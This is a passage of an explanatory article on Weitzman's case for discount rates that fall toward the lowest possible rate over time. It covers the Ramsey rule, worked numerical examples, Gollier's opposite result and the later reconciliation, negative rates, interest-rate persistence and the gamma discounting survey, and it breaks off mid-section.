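# Weitzman's case for discounting the far future at its lowest possible rate

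## Weitzman's argument for a falling discount rate

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall at different times. An analyst assessing a flood barrier, a nuclear waste store or a cut in carbon emissions reduces each future benefit by some percentage, the discount rate, for every year of delay, then compares the total with the cost. The exact rate matters moderately over ten or twenty years, but over centuries it can determine whether the benefits exceed the cost. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (1998) argued that nobody can know the right rate for the distant future, and that analysts should therefore act as if the rate falls over time towards the lowest value it might turn out to have.

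### Discount rates, discount factors and the Ramsey rule

The *discount rate* is the percentage by which a benefit's present value falls for each year the benefit is delayed. The *discount factor* is what one unit at a future date is worth now, which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines as the most that society should give up today to gain that unit. At a constant rate r, the factor after t years is exp(-rt), so it shrinks by the same proportion every year.

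The effect of discounting compounds quickly. Gollier (2024) calculates in *Discounting* that, at 5%, a guaranteed 100 due next year is worth 95.24 today, while the same amount due in a century is worth 0.76. Differences in the rate compound too, so a benefit a hundred years away counts for more than 54 times as much at 2% as at 6%.

Economists usually organise those disagreements with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

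discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which we discount well-being only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Gollier explains η with two people, John and Croesus, who consumes twice as much as John. Suppose people agree that a policy may take a dollar from John only if it gives Croesus at least four. Then η = 2. An economy growing at 2% doubles its consumption in about 35 years, so people then will be to us as Croesus is to John. An investment for them should therefore return at least four dollars for each dollar we invest, which over 35 years means about 4% a year. The formula gives the same answer when δ is zero.

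Economists have long disagreed about the value of δ. Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to give future well-being less weight. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012) reports that many of its contributors agree with him, except that they would allow for the chance that future generations never exist. The climate economist Nicholas Stern put that chance at 0.1% a year. On the other side, Kenneth Arrow calculated that under some plausible conditions a δ of zero would require the present generation to save over two thirds of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gave a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gave 5%. Greaves attributes their dispute over how fast to cut emissions almost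 entirely to the difference between these two rates.

A second way to set the rate is to use the return on capital. If society can earn 4% elsewhere, a project that returns 3% leaves future people with less than they could have had. The two methods give the same rate in an economy that saves the right amount, but they can give different rates in actual economies. Weitzman writes about the return on capital, but he lists pure time preference among the unknowns that affect it, and his argument requires only a range of possible rates, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

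### Why a constant rate looks wrong far out

*Deep discount* (The Economist, 1999) illustrates the problem with an example in which world output grows by 3% a year for two centuries and reaches $8 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 7%, then typical in cost-benefit analysis, that sum is worth about $10 billion today. By this reasoning, the world should spend no more than $10 billion, under $2 a person, to prevent the loss of a whole year's global output 200 years from now. The rationale is that the same money, invested at 7%, would grow enough to replace the lost output. This assumes that every generation in between leaves the fund alone, which nobody can promise.

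Weitzman found it perhaps even more disturbing that constant rates also shrink distant events relative to each other. At 3%, for example, a cataclysm four centuries from now should matter to us only about a twentieth as much as one three centuries from now, but almost no one feels this way.

Weitzman does not rest his case on the feeling, which may be poor evidence because people may fail to picture the difference between 300 years and 400. Other economists had already proposed low rates for the far future, some by ad hoc adjustment and some from formal axioms, and experiments had found that people apply falling rates in their own choices. Weitzman wanted a reason that would persuade an analyst with entirely conventional views about discounting.

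### The model and the proof

Weitzman considers a set of future scenarios and gives scenario j the probability p_j. Each scenario has its own path of interest rates, r_j(t). The paths all start near today's rate, then separate, and each approaches its own long-run limit. Under standard discounting, a dollar at time t in scenario j is worth a_j(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ r_j(s) ds) today.

The investment decision has to come before anyone knows which scenario is the real one, so Weitzman averages over them. The important choice is what to average. He takes the discount factors, not the rates:

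A(t) = Σ p_j a_j(t)

A(t) is the expected present value of a dollar at time t. Analysts who use it rank projects by *expected net present value*, which is gains minus costs, converted to today's money in each scenario and then averaged. Greaves points out that Weitzman gives no deeper justification for ranking projects this way, and Christian Gollier later drew the opposite conclusion from a different average.

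Weitzman then works back from the averaged factor to a rate. The *certainty-equivalent rate* is the single rate that gives the same present value as the averaging does. At a particular moment it is the proportional speed at which A(t) is shrinking:

R(t) = -A′(t)/A(t)

Differentiating A(t) and dividing through gives

R(t) = Σ w_j(t) r_j(t), with w_j(t) = p_j a_j(t) / A(t)

R(t) is an average of the scenario rates, with each rate weighted by its scenario's share of the total expected present value. Today every discount factor equals one, so R is the probability-weighted mean. As t grows, the present value of a high-rate scenario shrinks faster than that of the others, so its weight falls.

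To finish the proof, Weitzman compares any other scenario j with scenario 1, which has the lowest long-run rate. The ratio of j's weight to scenario 1's is p_j/p_1 times exp(-D), where D is the accumulated difference r_j - r_1. In the long run r_j stays above r_1, so D grows without limit and the ratio goes to zero. Scenario 1's share of the weight therefore tends to one, and R(t) tends to the lowest long-run rate.

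The formula for the weights also shows how fast this happens. When each scenario has a constant rate,

R′(t) = -Σ w_j(t) (r_j - R(t))²

which means that the certainty-equivalent rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates. The wider the spread, the faster the fall. Once one scenario holds nearly all the weight there is hardly any variance left, and the rate levels off.

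If capital earns a high return, benefits three centuries away are worth almost nothing today, so a mistake about them costs almost nothing in today's money. Those benefits have appreciable present value only if the return is low. An analyst planning for the far future is therefore mostly planning for the case where returns are low.

### What the proof assumes

Weitzman allows the long-run rates to be zero but not negative. If the rate in one scenario is always zero, the averaged discount factor never falls below that scenario's probability.

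The project must also be small relative to the world economy, and its payoff must not depend on how the world turns out. An example in Gollier's 2024 chapter shows how much the second condition matters. He supposes a 90% chance that consumption grows at 2.33% a year and a 10% chance that it shrinks at 1%, with η at 2 and no pure time preference. A certain $1,000 in a hundred years is then worth $747 today. A project with the same expected payoff that pays mostly in the shrinking economy is worth $4,068, and one that pays mostly in the growing economy is worth $83. Weitzman says only that correlation complicates the mathematics without changing his basic point.

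Finally, the uncertainty about the rate has to persist. Suppose a new coin toss each year sets the rate at 1% or 5%. High and low years then tend to average out, and the certainty-equivalent rate stays at about 2.98% for ever. Arrow and colleagues make the general point that the certainty-equivalent rate is constant when each year's rate is drawn independently from the same distribution. Weitzman's result requires a single toss to set the rate for the centuries that follow, or something close to that. If rates slowly drift back to a known average, he expects the result to hold for far-off centuries but fail over millennia.

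Weitzman explains this kind of uncertainty by asking how someone a century ago would have pictured the present. They could hardly have imagined computers or airplanes. A century from now, some "photon-based technology" may have replaced electronics and brought faster, cleaner growth than even the optimists of the 1990s expected. Or people may feel crowded, polluted and disappointed that productivity never again grew as it did between 1800 and 2000. These two futures imply very different returns on capital. The return depends on many things nobody can forecast, including the pace of invention, how much capital people accumulate, the state of the environment and relations between countries.

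Weitzman adds an argument from the economist Andrew Metrick. Even if interest rates do return to some average, we can only estimate that average, and an error in the estimate would not cancel out over time.

### A worked example

Suppose the rate is either 1% or 5% for ever, with equal probability, starting today. The mean is 3%.

| Years from now | Weight on the 1% scenario | Certainty-equivalent rate at that date | Average rate from today to that date | $1 million at that date, valued today | The same at a flat 3% |
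|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 2.61% | 2.80% | $756,000 | $741,000 |
| 50 | 88% | 1.48% | 2.13% | $344,000 | $223,000 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.07% | 1.67% | $187,000 | $49,800 |
| 200 | 99.97% | 1.00% | 1.35% | $67,700 | $2,480 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.00% | 1.07% | $23 | under a cent |

At ten years the uncertainty barely matters. At 200 years the present value is about 27 times what a flat 3% gives.

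The table shows two different rates. R(t) in Weitzman's proof is the rate at a given date, which converts, for example, value in year 200 into value in year 199. The average rate is the constant rate that would discount that value all the way back to today. It falls more slowly than R(t) because it includes the early years, when R(t) was still high, but both reach the same limit. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, in *Declining Discount Rates*, give average rates for a similar case, in which the rate is either 1% or 7%: 3.96% in year 1, 1.69% in year 100 and 1.17% in year 400. The year-400 figure is also 1.17% if the rate is either 1% or 5%, because by then the high-rate scenario contributes almost nothing to the expected present value.

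Making the low rate less likely delays the point at which it dominates but does not prevent it. If the 1% scenario has only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the certainty-equivalent rate starts at 4.96%. After about 115 years that scenario carries half the weight, and by year 200 the rate is down to about 1.1%. The word "possible" in Weitzman's title is therefore important, because an analyst who gives a very low rate even a remote chance must accept a schedule that eventually falls toward that rate.

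How soon the falling rate matters in practice depends on how far apart the possible rates are. According to the Pannell Discussions blog post *Weitzman discounting*, it makes no big difference within about 50 years, which is as far ahead as many government analyses go. But in the example above, where the rate is permanently either 1% or 5%, a benefit 50 years away is worth 54% more than at a flat 3%. That is a wide spread, and a narrower one would give a smaller correction.

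### Absolute and relative discounting

Weitzman applies the lowest rate only to years in the far future, though readers who know only his paper's title tend to think he applies it all the way back to the present. He illustrates the difference by dividing the future into two periods. Everyone knows the rate until some date T. After T, the rate is uncertain, with the known rate as its mean. The certainty-equivalent rate therefore stays constant until T and then begins to fall.

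Suppose the discount rate is known to be 3% for the first century, then is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability, from then on. Discounting over the first century reduces the value of every benefit due in year 100 or later by about 95%, before any further discounting for the later years. A benefit of $1 million in year 300 is therefore worth about $3,370 today, a third of one percent of the original sum. This is 27 times the $123 that a flat 3% rate would give. Applying 1% to all 300 years would give nearly $50,000, about fifteen times too much.

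Comparing two distant dates gives a very different result. A benefit of $1 million in year 400 is worth about $1,240 today, which is 37% of the present value of the same benefit in year 300. At a flat 3% rate, it would be 5%. Discounting over the first century doesn't affect this comparison because it reduces both amounts by the same proportion, and the remaining discounting is at very nearly 1%.

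Weitzman gives a good answer to one of the two complaints about constant rates. On his argument, a cataclysm in three centuries and one in four should get more nearly equal weight today, though not exactly equal unless the lowest possible rate is zero. He only partly answers the other complaint, that monumental events in the far future hardly matter today. If the rate for the early decades is high and well known, those events still have a small present value, however uncertain the rates for later centuries are.

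Another worry is that a falling schedule could make plans inconsistent over time. If the rate between years 100 and 200 looks low from today but higher once year 100 arrives, planners then may want to cancel what today's planners decided. Greaves holds that Weitzman's schedule raises this problem, but Arrow and colleagues deny it. They argue that any change of plan would respond to new information, and that nobody can be certain in advance that the plan will change.

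The 1% or 5% example suggests that both can be right, depending on what people learn. Today it is worth committing up to 36 cents in year 100 to gain a dollar in year 200. If people in year 100 have discovered that the rate is 1%, they will pay 37 cents and keep to the plan. If they have discovered that it is 5%, they will pay less than a cent and drop the plan for a good reason. But if they have learned nothing, still think the two rates equally likely, and restart the schedule, they will pay only 19 cents, and today's planners can foresee this. The defence by Arrow and colleagues works for uncertainty that experience resolves, such as that about growth. It works less well for doubt about ethics, which a century of observation may not resolve.

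### Forerunners and policy conclusions

In his opening footnote, Weitzman says he had had the idea for some time, but only hazily until Gollier (1997), *Discounting an Uncertain Future*, gave it a definite shape. Gollier had reached similar conclusions by a different argument, based on uncertain economic growth and the way people respond to risk. The following year's version, Gollier and Rochet (1998), *Discounting an Uncertain Future*, relies on *prudence*, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. A prudent society that is unsure how rich its descendants will be should set more aside for them, which means using a lower discount rate. In one simulation, certain growth of 48% over twenty years justifies a rate of 6.96%. When growth may be either zero or 75%, with nearly the same mean, the rate drops to 3.93%.

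For Gollier and Rochet, whether the rate should also fall with the time horizon is a separate question that depends on how risk aversion changes with wealth. Weitzman needs no assumption about this. As they observe, his agents are risk-neutral, and his result comes from the curvature of the discount factor alone. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1% adds more to the present value of a distant benefit than raising it from 3% to 5% takes away.

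Weitzman learned of two other forerunners after circulating his first draft. The economist Omar Azfar had made essentially the same point in a 1996 working paper, for different purposes. In finance, Dybvig, Ingersoll and Ross had proved in *Long forward and zero-coupon rates can never fall* that in a frictionless market with no riskless profits, the interest rate on loans of unlimited length never falls. The logic is close to Weitzman's. If today's rate for the infinitely distant future is already the lowest possible, news can raise it but cannot lower it.

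The policy conclusions in the 1998 paper are more modest than its title. Weitzman says that the fall in the rate may be large enough that anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis of a long-term environmental project, such as slowing global warming, should at least check whether it matters. Whether the low rates matter for a project depends on how far its effects extend beyond the period for which people know the rate. He adds that, other things being equal, the choice and strictness of policy for such long-term projects should probably lean towards what would be best if interest rates turned out low. He describes a schedule of rates that starts around today's best average estimate and falls to "the smallest imaginable rates", but he gives no numbers for it.

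## Gollier's opposite result and how the two were reconciled

Weitzman averages the possible values of a future dollar in today's money, and gives no deeper reason for choosing today. Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, compared values at the project's final date instead. He found that the same uncertainty about the return on capital then implies a certainty-equivalent rate that should rise over time towards the highest rate we think possible. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

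### Comparing the project with the market

Gollier supposes that we can invest a dollar for the future in one of two ways. One is a project certain to return 1% a year for 200 years. The other is the capital market, which will return either 0% or 5% a year throughout, with equal probability.

| | Market returns 0% | Market returns 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 put into the project, in year 200 | $7.32 | $7.32 | $7.32 |
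| $1 put into the market, in year 200 | $1 | $17,293 | $8,647 |
| Cost today of getting $7.32 to year 200 through the market | $7.32 | $0.0004 | $3.66 |

A planner who wants the largest average payoff in year 200 will choose the market, which yields about 1,180 times as much as the project. (Gollier's ratio of 2,363 is for the lucky scenario alone.) This planner is using *expected net future value*, which converts gains minus costs to money at the final date in each scenario and then averages the results. A planner who follows Weitzman looks at the last row instead. Getting $7.32 to year 200 costs an average of $3.66 through the market but $1 through the project, so this planner chooses the project.

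Gollier's certainty-equivalent rate R(t) solves

exp(R(t)·t) = Σ p_j exp(r_j t)

As t grows, the highest-rate scenario makes up more and more of the sum, just as the lowest-rate scenario came to make up most of Weitzman's average. If the rate is either 1% or 5% forever, Gollier's formula gives 4.33% over one century and 4.65% over two, while Weitzman's gives 1.67% and 1.35%.

Gollier's paper recommends discounting distant benefits at a higher rate than near ones, but in the postscript he writes that he believes he and Weitzman are both wrong, because both criteria are arbitrary and neither is based on anyone's actual preferences. A third option, ranking projects by their expected rate of return, would have produced a constant rate.

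For Gollier, the choice depends on which generation bears the risk. Under expected future value, the present generation invests a fixed sum and people in year 200 receive whatever it has grown to. Under expected present value, people in year 200 are guaranteed $7.32. The present generation learns the return and then pays the amount needed to provide that sum, which may be a fraction of a cent or the full $7.32.

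Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, argues that the two criteria apply to different questions. Suppose a euro invested today will become either a thousandth of a euro or a thousand euros. To get one euro on average, we need to invest only a five-hundredth of a euro. To guarantee one euro, we must pay about 500 euros on average. Buchholz thinks Gollier's criterion suits most investment decisions better, but that Weitzman's suits a fixed target, such as a ceiling on greenhouse gases that we must meet whatever the technology costs.

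Hepburn and Groom (2007), in *Gamma discounting and expected net future value*, considered other evaluation dates and found that the discount rate for a given year rises as the evaluation date moves later. In the example where the rate is either 1% or 5%, the average rate between now and year 200 is 1.35% if we average in today's money, 3% in year-100 money and 4.65% in year-200 money. But for any fixed evaluation date, the year-by-year rate falls over time. In year-200 money, it starts at almost 5% and falls to 3% by year 200. Gollier's rate rises with the length of the project only because he evaluates longer projects at later dates.

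### Counting what a dollar is worth to the people who get it

It would be odd if the merits of a flood barrier depended on the date at which an analyst valued its costs and benefits. The two criteria conflict because both add up dollars as if a dollar were worth the same in every scenario. An extra dollar would hardly matter to people made immensely rich by two centuries of 5% returns, but it would matter a great deal after two centuries of stagnation.

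Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, built this into a model, which they published in 2010. The planner decides on a small, safe project just before learning the return on capital. Once known, the return never changes, and people choose the best consumption plan for it.

Write m_j(t) for the value of an extra dollar at time t in scenario j. A project that costs k now and pays b at time t raises expected welfare if

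b Σ p_j m_j(t) ≥ k Σ p_j m_j(0)

People who plan well save until they are indifferent between consuming one more dollar now and investing it until t. In each scenario, therefore,

m_j(0) = m_j(t) exp(r_j t)

We can use this condition to remove either m_j(t) or m_j(0) from the inequality. That gives two expressions for the discount factor:

- in present-value form, Σ p_j m_j(0) exp(-r_j t) / Σ p_j m_j(0)
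- in future-value form, Σ p_j m_j(t) / Σ p_j m_j(t) exp(r_j t)

The present-value and future-value forms look like Weitzman's and Gollier's formulas with adjusted probabilities, and they are equal because both rewrite the same ratio of expected values. The weights in the present-value form do not depend on t, so Weitzman's proof still holds and the rate falls towards its lowest possible value. In the future-value form, the weights change with t. Dollars multiply fastest in the high-return scenario, but the value of each dollar to the people there falls just as fast.

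Logarithmic utility, where η = 1, makes this easy to see. With pure time preference δ and initial capital K, the best plan in scenario j is

C_j(t) = C_j(0) exp((r_j - δ)t), with C_j(0) = K(1 - exp(-δ))

In the logarithmic case, initial consumption does not depend on r_j. A high return makes saving more attractive but also makes people richer, and the two effects on today's spending cancel. An extra dollar today is therefore worth the same in every scenario, so m_j(0) drops out and the discount factor is Σ p_j exp(-r_j t), which is Weitzman's 1998 formula.

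In Gollier's own example, logarithmic utility makes a year-200 dollar worth 1/17,293 as much in the rich 5% world as in the poor 0% world. The market delivers $17,293 in the rich world and $1 in the poor one, so its payoff measured in poor-world dollars is $1 in both. In the same units, the project delivers $7.32 in the poor world and almost nothing in the rich one, an average of $3.66. The planner who judges by year 200 therefore also picks the project, by the same margin as Weitzman's planner.

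### What the reconciliation needs

If η is not 1, Weitzman's formula has the right shape but gives the wrong rates. Gollier worked out the direction of the error in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009). When η is above 1, people who learn that returns are high immediately spend more, so an extra dollar today is worth most in the low-return scenario. That scenario therefore gets more weight, and the correct rate is below Weitzman's. When η is below 1, the correct rate is above Weitzman's.

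The correction can be large. In the 1% or 5% example, with η at 2 and no pure time preference, someone who learns that the rate is 5% immediately consumes almost five times as much as someone who learns that it is 1%. The low-rate scenario therefore has 96% of the initial weight, and the certainty-equivalent rate starts at about 1.16%, compared with 3% in Weitzman's approach. Such a jump in spending is hard to take literally. It results from assuming that everyone discovers the permanent return at once and adjusts perfectly.

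Like Weitzman's original argument, the result needs shocks to returns to be permanent, or at least to have a permanent part. Gollier's 2009 paper explains this through precautionary saving. With a permanent shock, the rich and poor consumption paths diverge exponentially, so the risk facing distant generations grows faster than it would with independent shocks. A prudent society responds by saving more for them. With independent shocks, this precautionary motive is the same for each additional year, so it gives no reason for the discount rate to fall.

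### Objections to the settlement

Greaves finds that ordinary expected utility theory does not, in general, support either of the original criteria. It divides the average value of a future dollar by the average value of a present dollar, whereas expected net present value takes that ratio in each scenario and then averages the results. The two differ whenever the value of a present dollar is correlated with the ratio across scenarios. They agree in the logarithmic case because the value of a present dollar is the same in every scenario.

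Greaves finds widespread consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but continuing disagreement about why and under what conditions. Gollier, in a 2014 review of much the same literature, saw no consensus that falling discount rates are efficient.

Buchholz objects that the reconciliation adjusts the probabilities without any motive from decision theory. Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, adds that if we may adjust probabilities differently for each date, we can support almost any discounting formula. That is true of freely chosen adjustments, but Gollier and Weitzman's weights follow from the welfare function and the condition for optimal saving. The complaint is stronger against the idea that they solved the original puzzle, because they replaced its risk-neutral planner with one who is not risk-neutral.

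Risk neutrality means η = 0, so the Ramsey rule makes the discount rate equal to δ whatever growth turns out to be. A risk-neutral planner who is sure of δ should therefore have no uncertainty about the discount rate.

Traeger prefers to separate two effects that the puzzle combines. Uncertainty about how rich people will be makes a safe future payoff more valuable, so its discount rate falls as the payoff gets more distant. Uncertainty about a project's own return raises its average payoff, because compounding adds more when the return is high than it removes when the return is low. The longer the horizon, the higher the return a safe project needs to match that average. Both effects make distant payoffs more attractive than they would be without uncertainty, even though the first appears as a falling rate and the second as a rising one.

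Szekeres (2015), in *The Mechanics of the Weitzman-Gollier Puzzles*, rejects falling rates altogether. The argument starts from an investor who puts $1 into a market that returns either 1% or 5%, and asks what certain payoff this investor would accept instead. The annual return on that payoff depends on risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
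| 0.5 | 3.87% | 4.33% | 4.54% |
| 1 | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 1.8 | 1.82% | 1.43% | 1.29% |
| 2.5 | 1.46% | 1.23% | 1.15% |

Szekeres argues that Weitzman's method produces a falling rate for risk-neutral planners only because it runs the calculation backwards. A discount factor at 5% equals the future value of a dollar that shrinks by 5% a year. Averaging discount factors therefore amounts to averaging what is left after paying a storage fee, which is not a sound basis for judging productive investments.

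The arithmetic is right, but it does not prove the conclusion. Szekeres's own method gives falling rates whenever risk aversion is above 1. At 2 it reproduces Weitzman's formula, because the certain payoff is then the harmonic mean of the possible payoffs, which is one over the average discount factor. Szekeres replies that such rates apply only to benefits already adjusted for risk, and that risk neutrality is probably right for most public projects. Someone who thinks governments should care more about a dollar in a poor future than in a rich one has no reason to accept risk neutrality. Szekeres has a stronger argument that the result needs very persistent interest rates, and that nobody had yet conclusively shown such persistence.

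### Gollier's later criticism

In 2014 Gollier again criticised Weitzman's method, this time for producing rates that are too high. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2014) uses "gamma discounting" to mean averaging discount factors over uncertain future interest rates. The name comes from the gamma distribution that Weitzman used in 2001. Gollier's new model drops the assumption that everyone learns the truth immediately.

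Suppose a safe benefit is due in 60 years. We can discount it to year 30 at the interest rate that will prevail then, and from year 30 to today at a rate we can already observe. The benefit's value in year 30 is uncertain, and it will be high if interest rates are low. If periods of good and bad growth tend to last, low rates in year 30 will coincide with low consumption. The benefit will therefore be worth more when people are poorer, as insurance is. Gamma discounting takes a plain average of the possible values, which leaves out this insurance value.

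Gollier illustrates the size of the error by setting η to 2 and pure time preference to zero. In one example, growth over the first thirty years is uncertain, averaging about 3.3% a year, and the rate that emerges then continues forever.

| Years from now | Correct rate | Gamma discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.66% | 3.66% |
| 60 | 2.68% | 3.66% |
| 120 | 1.83% | 2.54% |
| 180 | 1.42% | 1.94% |

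A dollar in year 60 is worth 20 cents today, compared with 11 cents under gamma discounting. For a dollar in year 180, the figures are 7.7 cents and 3 cents.

A second example has people learning gradually. Growth varies around a long-run average that nobody knows. The best guess for it is m = 2%, with a standard deviation of s = 1 percentage point, and yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ = 4% around the true average. The correct average rate over t years is then

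R(t) = ηm - ½η²(σ² + s²t)

With η at 2, this gives 1.68% for a benefit in a hundred years. Gamma discounting gives 2.51%.

When growth shocks persist, these errors make Weitzman's schedule give too little weight to the far future, so they do not justify a constant rate. If good growth tended to follow bad, the schedule would give the far future too much weight. Gollier concludes that Weitzman is "mostly right, but for the wrong reasons", and that a list of possible interest rates is not enough to determine the discount rate, because we also need to know how rich people will be when each rate applies.

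The published version, Gollier (2016), has the same title and links the mistake to a hypothesis in finance. Gamma discounting is equivalent to the local expectations hypothesis, which says that bonds of every maturity have the same expected return over the next short period. Bond market data contradict that hypothesis. Gollier (2016) also finds that gamma discounters are time-inconsistent when growth shocks persist, because they neglect the same link between interest rates and consumption.

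### When a falling rate reverses plans

A falling schedule causes trouble when later planners restart it without having learned anything new, as in the 1% or 5% example. Greaves adds that a foreseeable reversal gives today's planner a strategic problem, because they must decide what to do now knowing that a later planner will try to undo it.

Gollier points out that a falling rate on consumption need not make a plan inconsistent over time. The plan is consistent if δ is constant and the schedule of rates comes from maximising expected welfare. It specifies what to do for each thing people might learn.

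His gradual-learning example shows how such instructions work in practice. Today's average rate for a benefit a century away is 1.68%. If growth averages 2% over the coming century, people in year 100 will be much surer of the long-run average and will discount a benefit another century away at about 3.4%. If growth averages only 1%, their rate will be about 1.68%, the same as ours. Today's planner would also use 3.4% given the same evidence, so the higher rate would not be a change of heart, though it might look like one to someone who saw only the rates.

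### Negative rates

Weitzman assumed that the lowest possible rate was zero or higher. That limit no longer holds once the rate depends on how rich people will be in the future. In Gollier's gradual-learning example, R(t) falls in a straight line and drops below zero after 184 years, so a safe dollar in year 200 is worth more than a dollar today. This happens because a long decline in consumption always remains possible in the model.

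Even a small chance of decline can make a guaranteed future dollar worth more than a dollar now. In Gollier's two-scenario example, there is a 10% chance that consumption shrinks at 1% a year. A guaranteed future dollar is worth less than a dollar now for the first 115 years or so, and more after that. A guaranteed $1,000 in year 200 is worth about $5,460 today. Nearly all of that value comes from the scenario in which our descendants are much poorer than we are.

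Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, extend Weitzman's and Gollier's results to argue that a negative rate may be justified for the long-run effects of climate policy, because future growth is uncertain and cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in scenarios where the climate turns out badly. If the poorest populations are also the most vulnerable to climate change, a policy that protects them should be discounted at a lower rate than average consumption would suggest. Fleurbaey and Zuber would give the worst off more priority than standard utilitarian calculations do.

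Their case applies only to policies of this kind. A project that pays off mainly if the economy booms should face a higher rate, since its benefits go to people who need them least. Storage also limits how far below zero the rate can go in practice. Gollier's 2014 model does not let people store goods, so those who fear a poorer future cannot put something aside for it. If they could keep goods safe for two centuries at no cost, they should never accept a safe project that returned less than it cost, however poor they expected their descendants to be.

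## How far the rate should fall, and what governments do

How far the discount rate should fall is partly an empirical question. The models of Weitzman and Gollier can produce a schedule of rates that barely changes or one that drops below zero, depending on how widely the possible rates are spread and on their *persistence*, meaning how long a high or low rate tends to last once it occurs.

### Why short-lived shocks barely lower the rate

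The certainty-equivalent rate stays close to the mean when high and low years average out, as the yearly coin toss between 1% and 5% showed. It keeps falling only while each further year adds more uncertainty about the sum of the yearly rates than the year before did. That happens when high years tend to follow high years, so that deviations from the mean add up instead of cancelling out.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose the rate is m today, random shocks disturb it every year, and a share ρ of any deviation from m survives into the next year. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly rate in the long run. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the certainty-equivalent rate in year t is

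R(t) = m - ½s² × (1 + ρ)/(1 - ρ) × (1 - ρᵗ)²

In the table, m is 3% and s is one percentage point. In the last row, a single draw today fixes the rate forever, so the formula becomes R(t) = m - s²t.

| Time for half of a deviation to disappear | Rate in year 100 | Rate in year 200 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (ρ = 0.9) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 34 years (ρ = 0.98) | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
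| 69 years (ρ = 0.99) | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Never | 2.0% | 1.0% | keeps falling |

The same spread of rates therefore lowers the rate in year 200 by either 0.1 or 2 percentage points, depending only on how persistent the rates are.

As Weitzman expected, his result holds in the model for centuries but fails over millennia if rates drift back to a known average. When half of a deviation takes 69 years to disappear, the certainty-equivalent rate keeps falling for three or four centuries, much as it would if the changes were permanent. Over several thousand years, many high and low spells average out and the rate settles at 2%, although yearly rates well below that remain possible.

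### Two centuries of interest rates

Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, tried to measure persistence by fitting two models to two hundred years of US interest rates. In a *random walk*, each year's rate is last year's rate plus a new shock, and nothing pulls it back. In a *mean-reverting* model, the rate tends to return to a long-run average.

In the random-walk model, the certainty-equivalent rate falls from 3% now to 2% after 100 years, 1% after 200 and 0.5% after 300. In the mean-reverting model, the rate is still above 3% after 200 years. It falls to 2% after 300 years and 1% after 400, in each case two centuries later than in the random-walk model.

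That delay greatly affects present values. If the random-walk rate moves in a straight line between the published points, $1 million due in 200 years is worth about $18,000 today. On the mean-reverting model it is worth less than $2,500. For benefits 400 years away, Newell and Pizer found that uncertainty multiplies the present value given by conventional discounting by 7,000 on the random walk and by 30 on the mean-reverting model, so the choice of model changes the answer by a factor of more than 200.

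The historical data were not enough to show which of the two models was right. A slow return to the average looks much like no return at all unless the record covers many cycles. If the true ρ is 0.98, for example, 200 yearly observations estimate it with a standard error of about 0.014, so a value of 1 is well within the usual margin of error. Newell and Pizer judged the random walk more compelling, though the data did not settle the question. Under that model, uncertainty about the rate doubles the expected present value of slowing climate change. The data also come from a single country with an unusually successful economy, so they may understate the range of possible futures.

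### Asking economists instead

For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked economists what real interest rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to slow climate change. He received 2,160 answers, with a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3%. A panel of 50 eminent economists gave almost the same figures.

He then treated the answers as a probability distribution for the true rate. The *gamma distribution*, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and has a long tail of high values, fitted them well and makes the averaging easy. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average discount factor is

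A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(-μ²/σ²)

The speed at which A(t) shrinks gives the certainty-equivalent rate:

R(t) = μ/(1 + tσ²/μ)

| Years from now | Rate at that date | $1 million at that date, valued today | The same at a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | $697,000 | $670,000 |
| 50 | 1.9% | $262,000 | $135,000 |
| 100 | 1.2% | $123,000 | $18,300 |
| 200 | 0.7% | $48,300 | $335 |
| 300 | 0.5% | $26,200 | $6 |

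For practical use, Weitzman suggested rounded discount rates of 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300 and zero after that.

The rate falls towards zero because a gamma distribution always gives some probability to rates just above zero. Rates below 1% have about 11% of the probability at the start, but they account for about three quarters of the present value of a dollar in year 200. The rates for the distant future therefore depend on a small minority of respondents, and on the shape of the fitted curve where there are few answers.

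The method also assumes as much persistence as possible, because Weitzman's formula applies for ever the single rate that each economist named. Such a survey measures how much economists disagree, but it cannot show whether actual rates stay high or low for centuries, the question Newell and Pizer could not settle.

### Disagreement about ethics and errors in forecasting

In *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015), the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom questioned whether the spread of answers measures the right thing. They pointed out that economists may name different rates because they disagree about ethics, for instance about pure time preference, or because they agree on what the rate should measure, such as the future return on capital, but forecast it differently.

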